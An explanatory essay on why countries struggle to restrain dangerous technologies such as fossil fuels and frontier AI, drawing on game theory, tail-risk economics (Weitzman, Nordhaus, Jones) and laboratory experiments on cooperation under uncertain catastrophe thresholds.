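# Coordination problems in avoiding dangerous technologies, from fossil fuels to AI

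## What makes a dangerous technology hard to give up?

Some technologies benefit whoever adopts them but risk catastrophe for everyone, including people who never used them. Fossil fuels are the longest-running case. They still supply most of the world's energy, and burning them warms the planet. Frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, is the newest. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer raise similar difficulties. Governments and companies could in principle choose restraint, which means deciding not to develop, deploy or expand a technology when they could. But each may have good reason to leave the restraint to others. They have a coordination problem when their separate choices lead to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together.

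In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) groups together fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology (the design of new life forms, mostly microorganisms) and AI. All four are exceptionally powerful and could bring great benefit or catastrophe. They are also hard to control. Engineers struggle to guarantee that the technology will work as intended, since a designed microbe, for instance, may mutate and escape from a laboratory. Bess thinks it is even harder to govern the political, economic and military competition through which people bring the technology into use. In all four fields, he finds people arguing that if they hold back, someone else will get there first and they will be at that rival's mercy.

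Bess adds that all four technologies have a potential for runaway exponential growth. This description fits a nuclear chain reaction or a spreading microbe better than it fits coal, and he concedes that nothing about how fossil fuels work is exponential. He is referring to world energy consumption, which grew by as much between 2000 and 2010 as it had between 1910 and 1960.

The technologies in this group differ widely in how hard they are to make and hide. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and big enrichment plants, and their radioactivity helps outsiders find them. Bess expects synthetic biology and advanced AI to be much easier to make and hide. In his book, published in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he saw no immediate existential danger from AI, expected mainly job losses over the next decade or two, and placed the serious problem of control three to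 five decades away. AI companies have since moved much faster than he expected.

None of this makes the spread of a technology inevitable, and Bess offers supersonic passenger flight as proof. Engineers built the Concorde, but airlines found it too expensive to run, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Supersonic flight was easy to give up, however, because an airline that stayed out of it saved money whatever its rivals did. Coal has been harder to give up for most of the past two centuries, because a country that did so would have borne the cost alone and shared the benefit with the whole world.

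### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that no market price includes. The owner of a power station pays for the coal but not for the damage that the carbon dioxide does elsewhere. In *Climate change*, his Nobel lecture in economics, William Nordhaus (2018) ranks global warming as the most significant environmental externality, partly because so many daily activities contribute to it and the harm spreads over the entire planet.

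A stable climate is also a public good. One person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can exclude people who did not help protect it. Because they can't be excluded, people are tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without contributing themselves.

In an example from Nordhaus, a country spends $100 on cutting emissions and spares the world $200 of damage. The country itself might receive only $20 of that benefit, leaving it $80 worse off. If ten identical countries each spend $100, each receives $200 in benefits and ends up $100 better off. But a country that spends nothing while the other nine pay gains $180. Each country therefore does better by not spending, even though it wants the others to spend.

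In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, an individual reasons that their contribution will not make an inadequate supply of a good adequate, and that they can have the good without contributing if the supply is already adequate. The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily serve their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career collecting exceptions to this claim, recalls that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The ecologist Garrett Hardin told the best-known version of the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where herders each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it. His remedy was "mutual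 coercion".

Olson made an exception for small groups. Their members may contribute something, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. Nordhaus sees this in NATO, where the United States accounted for 70% of the members' total defence spending in 2018. That figure somewhat overstates the American contribution, since US forces also have duties outside the alliance. Still, even when some members of a group free-ride, others usually contribute.

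Such reasoning leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). If all ten countries in the example go on burning coal, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a country that cut its emissions alone would lose $80. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and here all ten countries would prefer a different one that none can reach alone.

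### The same cost, two different games

The problem's difficulty depends on how restraint produces benefits. Two small games show this. In each game, two countries, A and B, choose at the same time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that restrains itself loses 3 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If both countries restrain themselves, each gains 2 twice and loses 3, for a total of 1. If only A does, A gains 2 and loses 3, for a total of −1, while B gains 2 and loses nothing. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

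| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not restrain** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If country B shows restraint, country A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by not doing so. If B does not show restraint, A gets −1 by showing restraint and 0 by not doing so. A therefore does better without restraint whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for neither country to show restraint, which gives each 0, although both prefer the outcome where both show restraint and each gets 1.

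Suppose the two leaders meet beforehand and promise each other to show restraint. Whether or not A believes B's promise, A does best by breaking its own, and it gets 2 if B keeps its word. B can reason the same way, so the promises change nothing. Better communication or a clearer understanding of the danger would not help, because both sides already fully understand the situation.

Now suppose that the harm comes all at once, as a catastrophe that follows if the activity passes a threshold. A country still loses 3 by restraining itself, and each country loses 5 if the catastrophe happens. The two avoid it only if both restrain themselves.

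| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −3, −3 | −8, −5 |
| **A does not restrain** | −5, −8 | −5, −5 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B restrains, A gets −3 by restraining and −5 by not restraining, so it restrains too. If B does not restrain, A would pay 3 for restraint and still suffer the disaster, for a total of −8, so it does better by not restraining. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries restrain and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the first. Neither can gain by free-riding, because the good exists only if both contribute.

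Promises are useful in this game because each country wants to show restraint if it believes the other will. If B believes A's promise, B will show restraint, and it is then in A's interest to keep the promise. Neither side gains by lying, because a country that doesn't show restraint gets −5 whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a successful lie raises the liar's payoff from 0 to 2.

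A still has to trust B enough for restraint to make sense. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint then gives A an average of −3*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 8, while going ahead gives it −5 for sure, so A should restrain only if *p* is above 3/5. A government that thinks the odds are even will go ahead, even if it sincerely prefers that both hold back. Having more countries involved makes this worse. If ten countries must all restrain and their decisions are independent, each would have to be about 95% sure of every one of the other nine for the combined probability to exceed 3/5.

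In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Scott Barrett (2016) argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce environmental agreements but find it relatively easy to coordinate, and he uses simple games of this sort to explain why. Barrett uses "coordination" only for games in which players want to match one another, such as the stag hunt, while the broad sense of "coordination problem" also covers the prisoner's dilemma. A credible exchange of promises may be enough for countries in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma without some way of penalizing defection. Real technologies seldom fit either game neatly. Warming, for example, does more damage as it rises, and it may also push ice sheets or ocean currents past tipping points.

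### Promises without an enforcer

Within a country, the familiar remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is for the government to fine anyone who does not show restraint. With the payoffs above, any fine larger than 1 is enough. A fine of 2, for example, cuts the free-rider's payoff from 2 to 0, which is less than the 1 that restraint brings, and cuts the payoff for joint failure from 0 to −2, which is worse than restraining alone. Restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other party does. Taxation works on the same principle. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism.

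Nobody can levy such a fine on states. Nordhaus notes that under international law, a majority of countries cannot require the rest to share a global burden. Countries can refuse to join an environmental treaty or leave it later, so the treaty itself must make free-riding unattractive. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Because no one can compel states to cooperate, they operate in what Bess describes as a self-help system, where each nation fends for itself. Bess wants to replace this system gradually with global governance.

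Repeated dealings can partly replace an enforcer. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each restrains until the other fails to, then never restrains again. Let *w* be the weight that a country gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It is lower if the government is impatient or the relationship may end. Continued restraint is worth 1 + *w* + *w*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 2 now and 0 in every later year. Restraint is therefore at least as good whenever *w* is 1/2 or more. At *w* = 0.9, restraint is worth 10 and cheating is worth 2.

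Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A country wants to follow the rule if it expects the other to follow it, but won't start restraining itself if it expects the other never to do so. Promises become useful again because they can move both countries from mistrust to following the rule.

The arrangement depends on several conditions that may not hold for a dangerous technology. Each side has to notice cheating. If a violation stays hidden for a second year, the cheat collects the payoff of 2 twice, and the minimum weight on the future that makes honesty worthwhile rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A third hidden year raises it to about 0.79. Verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, can therefore make up for a good deal of impatience. The threat of retaliation must also be believable, which is difficult because a country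 that abandons restraint to punish a cheat gives up its own benefits from cooperation. After the cheating, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a potential cheat may count on that. Barrett (1998) concludes that international cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free-riders, rather than that of making countries comply with what they have signed.

The threat of retaliation deters a country only if others can punish it later for what it gains now. If a single violation could cause the catastrophe, or give the violator a lead that nobody can later reverse, retaliation comes too late to deter it. Slow damage also weakens the threat. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions now will arrive decades from now, and Nordhaus observes that the present generation can free-ride on future ones, who have no way to retaliate.

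Anyone who hopes to limit such a technology faces three questions. Why does restraint fail even when the danger is well known? Can the long experience with climate change guide efforts on AI, or do the two differ too much in their costs, the parties involved and their speed? If promises need a power to enforce them, how much freedom would states and individuals have to give up to that power?

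## Why does a small chance of catastrophe not stop a useful technology?

Suppose a project will earn 10 for the country that builds it but carries a 5% chance of a disaster costing 1,000, split equally among ten countries, including the builder. The expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 50 in total, or 5 per country. If the project goes ahead, the ten countries together lose 40 on average. The builder goes ahead anyway because its gain of 10 exceeds its own expected loss of 5.

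A government would hold back only if it put the chance of disaster above 10%, but for the ten countries as a group, the project stops being worthwhile at 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, a government can judge the danger correctly and still go ahead with a project the group would reject.

If all ten countries build such a project, with independent risks and a disaster that can happen only once, the chance of disaster rises to about 40%, so each country expects to lose 40 for a gain of 10. Yet each has a stronger incentive to build than before. If the other nine have already gone ahead, a tenth project raises the chance of disaster by only about three percentage points. Its builder expects to lose only about 3 more and still gains 10, which puts the ten countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

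In these calculations, the 5% is a known figure and a loss of 1,000 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100. Both assumptions are doubtful for an unprecedented catastrophe.

### When the worst case dominates the sum

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome whose harm is far greater than the expected or typical harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that such risks can overwhelm the usual cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

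The chance of catastrophe depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get more extreme. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.13% (Conte and Kelly, 2021). At six standard deviations, the probability is about one in a billion, more than a million times smaller. Probabilities fall much more slowly in a distribution with a fat tail. One common type is the Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 3, each doubling of an event's size makes it only eight times rarer.

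Weitzman argues that limited knowledge of a risk fattens the tails of its probability distribution. Suppose scientists know that the warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide follows a bell curve, but not how wide the curve is. They must estimate the width from a limited number of studies, and the true curve may be much wider than they estimate. Averaging over the possible widths produces a distribution with a fat tail. More studies make the tail fall faster, but no finite number makes it thin, because extreme outcomes are too rare to observe and the studies mostly add knowledge about ordinary ones.

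The argument also depends on risk aversion. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much to someone left with a hundredth. Weitzman calculates how much people today would give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. He multiplies the value of that unit in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adds up the results. In his model, as the futures get worse, the value of the unit grows exponentially while the probability shrinks much more slowly. The sum therefore has no upper limit, and expected loss can grow without bound for the same reason.

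Nobody can pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, at which civilisation in effect dies. He derives this minimum from the value that a society places on its own survival. In one of his examples, a society that values survival at 1,000 times its consumption per person should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it values survival at 100 times consumption, roughly the usual estimate for an individual life, the figure is 33%.

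Weitzman estimated the chance of extreme warming from 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, adding an allowance for the gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and saw the uncertainty as a reason for more concern. He also listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" as possible catastrophes, but he thought climate change was the most worrying. His 1% estimate for warming above 20°C was about 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid strike over the same two centuries.

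William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft, he shows that besides a fat tail, the theorem requires the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. With a Pareto tail, the risk-aversion coefficient must be at least one higher than the tail's exponent, so at least 4 if the exponent is 3.

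Nordhaus also finds it unrealistic to assume that avoiding catastrophe has unlimited value. On Weitzman's original assumptions, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in a hundred billion billion. In practice, societies tolerate a tiny chance of catastrophe when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus used output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how fat the tail of economic disasters has been. He found an exponent of about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even with the lower figure, the risk-aversion coefficient would have to be about 3.4 for Weitzman's argument to hold. But each of these collapses struck a country that could still trade with others and receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. Weitzman's argument concerns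 events that past experience does not cover.

Nordhaus also used Antarctic ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, which would rule out the more extreme warming in the tail of the probability distribution. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of objection, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such heat would do.

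Later evidence is mixed. Anthoff and Tol, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated how fat the tail is in three widely used models of the damage done by carbon emissions. Two did not support the theorem. The third supported it under most estimation methods, provided the future was weighted heavily.

Weitzman (2011) said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Nordhaus's objections are strong against the claim that expected losses are infinite, but weaker against Weitzman's complaint that analysts discard the worst outcomes for convenience. The 83% and 33% figures come from the same formula and differ only because of a number that nobody can measure.

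In the ten-country example, a builder who accepted the theorem in full would stop, because a tenth of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. If the loss is only very large, the builder again compares its own share of the loss with its gain.

### How much extinction risk would AI's benefits justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs a similar gamble for AI. He leaves free-riding aside by imagining a planner who counts everyone's welfare and decides how long to use AI. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of use brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures, and he is interested in how the decision changes with the assumptions.

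Much depends on the utility function, which converts consumption per person, *c*, into well-being. Jones uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *u*(*c*) = *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

The coefficient of risk aversion, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as consumption rises. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, as in the United States today, where a year of life is valued at around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000.

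Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death. The planner should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss of life cancels the gain in consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, but how quickly depends heavily on γ. In the table, today's consumption equals 1.

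| γ | Utility | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log *c* | 6 + log *c* | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, well-being keeps rising as consumption grows, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7 and is already 6. Unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would take away all of it. High risk aversion leads to caution in both models, in Weitzman's because it makes the losses enormous and in Jones's because it makes the gains small.

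If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three functions applies. A 2% risk of losing something worth six years of consumption is an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

In a second model, AI poses a single extinction risk, at the moment it is adopted. Even if AI immediately delivered infinite consumption, the planner would accept a risk of at most 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3. With log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

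Medical progress would greatly raise the acceptable risk, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth and γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. But Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and so would accept less risk.

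He also points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and may accept larger gambles. Governments could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree on whether to use it.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI becomes safer. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Tom Houlden, 2024) adds the option to pause to the model. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the new version some delay is best under certain assumptions.

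### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how fast a society that can learn about a technology's dangers over time should adopt it, with generative AI as an example. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Jones, summarising an earlier version of their work, links the case for delay to partly irreversible costs.

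An example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of being harmful and causing damage of 300. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 100 − 60, or 40, so a society that had to make a final decision now would adopt it. But suppose the society could learn from research within a year whether the technology is harmful. It could then give up the first year's benefit and adopt the technology only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 80% of 90, or 72. Waiting is better because adoption cannot be undone. If the society could withdraw a harmful technology after one year and avoid the damage, immediate adoption would be worth 82, and it would have no reason to wait.

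Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This holds when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more productive technology then does more harm if it turns out to be dangerous.

Companies that do not bear all the damage from a technology will not adopt it at the best pace for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating all sectors uniformly helps but is generally not enough. They suggest that combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors could work best, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

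The case for waiting is weaker among countries, because a country that waits gives up the early gains and is still exposed to the dangers of whatever its rivals adopt. And waiting helps only if the danger becomes apparent before the catastrophe.

### Dangers without precedent

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies neglect rare catastrophes even when precaution would be worthwhile. People who share a pasture or fishery can watch it decline and learn to manage it, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

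Wiener gives three reasons for this neglect. The first is a lack of memories. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind. After a flood, people can easily imagine another, but they have no memory of an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity.

People also become numb to very large numbers. In experiments published in 1997 by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants valued aid that would save 4,500 refugees less when the refugee camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. Concern for victims does not grow in proportion to their number, so people do not put a thousand times the effort into preventing a disaster that is a thousand times larger.

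Finally, the law deters large catastrophes poorly because the victims may not survive to sue, and those responsible may not survive to be punished or may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a company with assets of 100 builds the project from the ten-country example. Even if a court held it liable for the entire loss of 1,000, it could pay at most 100. Its expected liability would therefore be 5 instead of 50, which is less than the gain of 10, so the project would still be attractive.

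The public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener expects it to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best argument for acting early is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than uncertainty itself. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe may increase the risk of another, so they too need careful analysis.

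### Easy to change, hard to foresee

Even when experience provides warnings, they may come late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but struggle to foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

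Fossil fuels fit this description in part. Early industrialists had little reason to suspect that coal would alter the climate. Countries then built power stations, transport systems and cities around fossil fuels, and the owners of fossil assets gained a strong interest in keeping them in use. Weitzman notes that the climate takes centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases, so a government that waits for unmistakable damage has already committed its successors to more damage. He also recognises the opposite risk, that early investment in other energy sources could prove partly unnecessary and impossible to recover.

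But ignorance explains only the early commitment to fossil fuels. As Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy* points out, scientists discovered global warming in the 19th century, yet most greenhouse gas emissions have occurred since 1980, while governments and researchers were looking for solutions.

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to respond to AI before its risks and benefits are unmistakable, because by then the best time for proportionate action will probably have passed. They think transformative AI may arrive within about ten years, and lawmakers often fail to keep up with much slower technologies. A government can build this capacity without deciding now whether to restrict AI, and without giving up the technology's benefits while rivals enjoy them, as restraint would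 require.

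## Would countries cooperate if they knew where the danger began?

A country in a stag hunt holds back if it trusts the others to do the same, because it knows its own lapse would cause the catastrophe. It can be sure of this only if it knows where the threshold is, and governments rarely do. Researchers have used laboratory games with small sums of money to test how much this uncertainty matters.

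*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which people played in groups of six. Each player received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

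A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Only the groups facing a 90% risk therefore had a clear financial reason to reach the target, and only about half of them did, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their players had paid nearly the full amount and could still lose the rest of their money. They knew exactly how much they had to raise, but they had no way to agree in advance on who would pay what.

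### Ten players and 150 chips

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let the players communicate and varied what they knew. Each game had ten players, who could each buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. The chips represent cuts in emissions, with the cheap ones standing for ordinary measures and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

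Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and brings the group €0.50, but only €0.05 of that goes back to the buyer. The threshold makes it a stag hunt, with two Nash equilibria. In one, all ten players buy 15 chips each and end up with €12.50 apiece. Nobody gains by free-riding, since a player who buys none while the others buy 15 saves €6 but loses €0.75 in benefits and €15 in the catastrophe, and ends up with €2.75. In the other equilibrium, nobody buys any chips and everyone ends up €4 down, but one player can add at most 20 chips, which is too few to avert the catastrophe alone.

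Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these non-binding proposals and pledges, and then all the players chose at the same time. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups. They practised five times with changing partners and then played once for real money. The instructions did not mention the climate.

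Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Another ten knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For a third set, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. The last ten groups knew neither figure. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown numbers after the players had chosen, with every value in the range equally likely.

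When players knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe, including all ten that did not know how large the loss would be. When players did not know the threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. Those four also suffered catastrophe when the wheel was spun.

The groups that knew both figures bought 151 chips on average, and those unsure only of the loss bought 156. When the threshold was uncertain, the averages were 77 and 80. Buying 200 chips would have removed the risk and left each player €10 up. At 77 chips, the average player lost about €0.90 at best. Players still bought more than the zero chips that pure self-interest would suggest. In the groups unsure only of the threshold, 30% of players bought no chips and 36% bought exactly ten, the number available at the cheap price.

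Players' promises also became less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. In the groups that knew both figures, players proposed a target of 152 chips on average, pledged 147 and bought 151. In the groups unsure only of the threshold, they proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two failures were each caused by one person who bought far fewer. When they didn't know it, most bought fewer than they had pledged, and many said afterwards that they had used their announcements to get others to contribute. The uncertain threshold therefore seems to have turned the game from a stag hunt, in which players keep their promises, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which they break them.

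### Why a little uncertainty is enough

An uncertain threshold weakens the deterrent because each chip then makes only a small difference to the risk. Suppose all the other players are doing their share to make the group safe, and one player considers withholding one expensive chip. This saves €1 but gives up €0.05 in benefits, for a net saving of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range ten chips wide, one missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Since a catastrophe would cost the player €15, the expected loss is €1.50, and withholding the chip does not pay. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss falls to €0.75, and withholding the chip pays. At a width of 100 chips, the expected loss is €0.15.

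The two sides balance at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In general, full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium as long as

width of the uncertain range ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*),

where *X* is each player's loss in a catastrophe, *c* is the price of a dear chip and *b* is what one chip pays back to its buyer. Beyond this dividing line, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

The group would still gain from the chip. At a width of 100, it costs €1, returns €0.50 to the ten players combined and cuts their combined expected loss by €1.50. But the buyer pays the full €1 and gets a tenth of the benefit, as in the example of the country that gambles with nine others' safety.

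Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). They varied the width of the range but kept the rules and the average threshold of 150 the same. They compared the choices of 500 students, 300 of them new and 200 from the earlier experiment.

| Where the threshold could lie | Chips needed to be safe | Average bought by a group | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that removed all risk |
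|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 160 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 165 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 200 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

With a range of 145–155 chips, just inside the dividing line, four groups removed the risk entirely and the other six left a chance of catastrophe between 30% and 80%. Those four groups had no obvious fair share to aim for, since 155 chips do not divide equally among ten people. With a range of 140–160, all ten groups bought fewer than 140 chips, which made catastrophe certain.

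The count of failures makes the break look sharper than it was. One group at 140–160 bought 139 chips, one short of having some chance of escape. Contributions also shrank as the range widened beyond the dividing line, where the theory predicts they should all be zero. But average purchases fell by nearly a quarter when the range widened from 10 to 20 chips and only slightly when it widened from 20 to 30, which is good evidence that behavior changes close to where the formula puts the line.

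The figure of 15.8 chips comes from the prices in the game and has no meaning outside it. A larger loss raises the figure, and more expensive chips lower it. If each player stood to lose €100, it would be about 105 chips, and cooperation would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In principle, then, fear of a sufficiently terrible catastrophe could keep a group cooperating despite a great deal of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, because the average loss was €15 in every version.

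### Can an early warning rescue cooperation?

If uncertainty about the threshold is the obstacle, better science might remove it. Climate researchers look for early warning signals, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, that an ice sheet or another part of the climate system is approaching a tipping point. Governments would receive such a signal after years of negotiating without knowing where the threshold was, whereas each of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had the same information throughout.

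Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) built the delay into their experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played a game like Milinski's in groups of six. Each player had $40 for the ten rounds, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. They announced proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

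Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 started out knowing only that it lay between $0 and $240. Ten of these learned nothing more. In the sixth round, an unexpected announcement narrowed the range to $84–156 for another ten groups and to $108–132 for the last ten.

| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
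| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning did not help. Groups given the sharper warning contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups given no warning. They were also more likely to avoid catastrophe (61% against 42%), but with only ten groups in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant.

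Even among the groups with the sharper warning, only two in ten raised the $132, or $22 per person, needed to be sure of safety. Most settled near the middle of the range, at about $20 per person, or $120 in total. That is close to the total of about $125 that Hurlstone and colleagues' simplified model of the game predicts for self-interested players.

The groups that never received a warning did better than Barrett and Dannenberg's results would suggest. They contributed $101, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group and far above the $11 that the model predicts for selfish players. Repeated rounds probably helped, because players could see whether others were keeping their pledges and respond, although contributions declined towards the end. Part of the difference also comes from the rules. When the range starts at $0, every dollar adds some safety, while in the 100–200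 game the first 100 chips add none. The two success rates therefore do not measure cooperation on the same scale.

A warning must also come early enough for countries to act on it. The surest way to learn where a threshold lies is to get close to it, and by then it may be too late to turn back. Some tipping points may give no signal, and false alarms could make governments ignore a real warning.

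### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate negotiations. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C but pledged cuts too small to achieve it, much as the players pledged less than they had proposed. This resemblance proves little by itself, because governments free-riding on gradual damage would also set an ambitious goal and fall short of it. The experiments are better evidence of the cause because they changed only what players knew about the danger.

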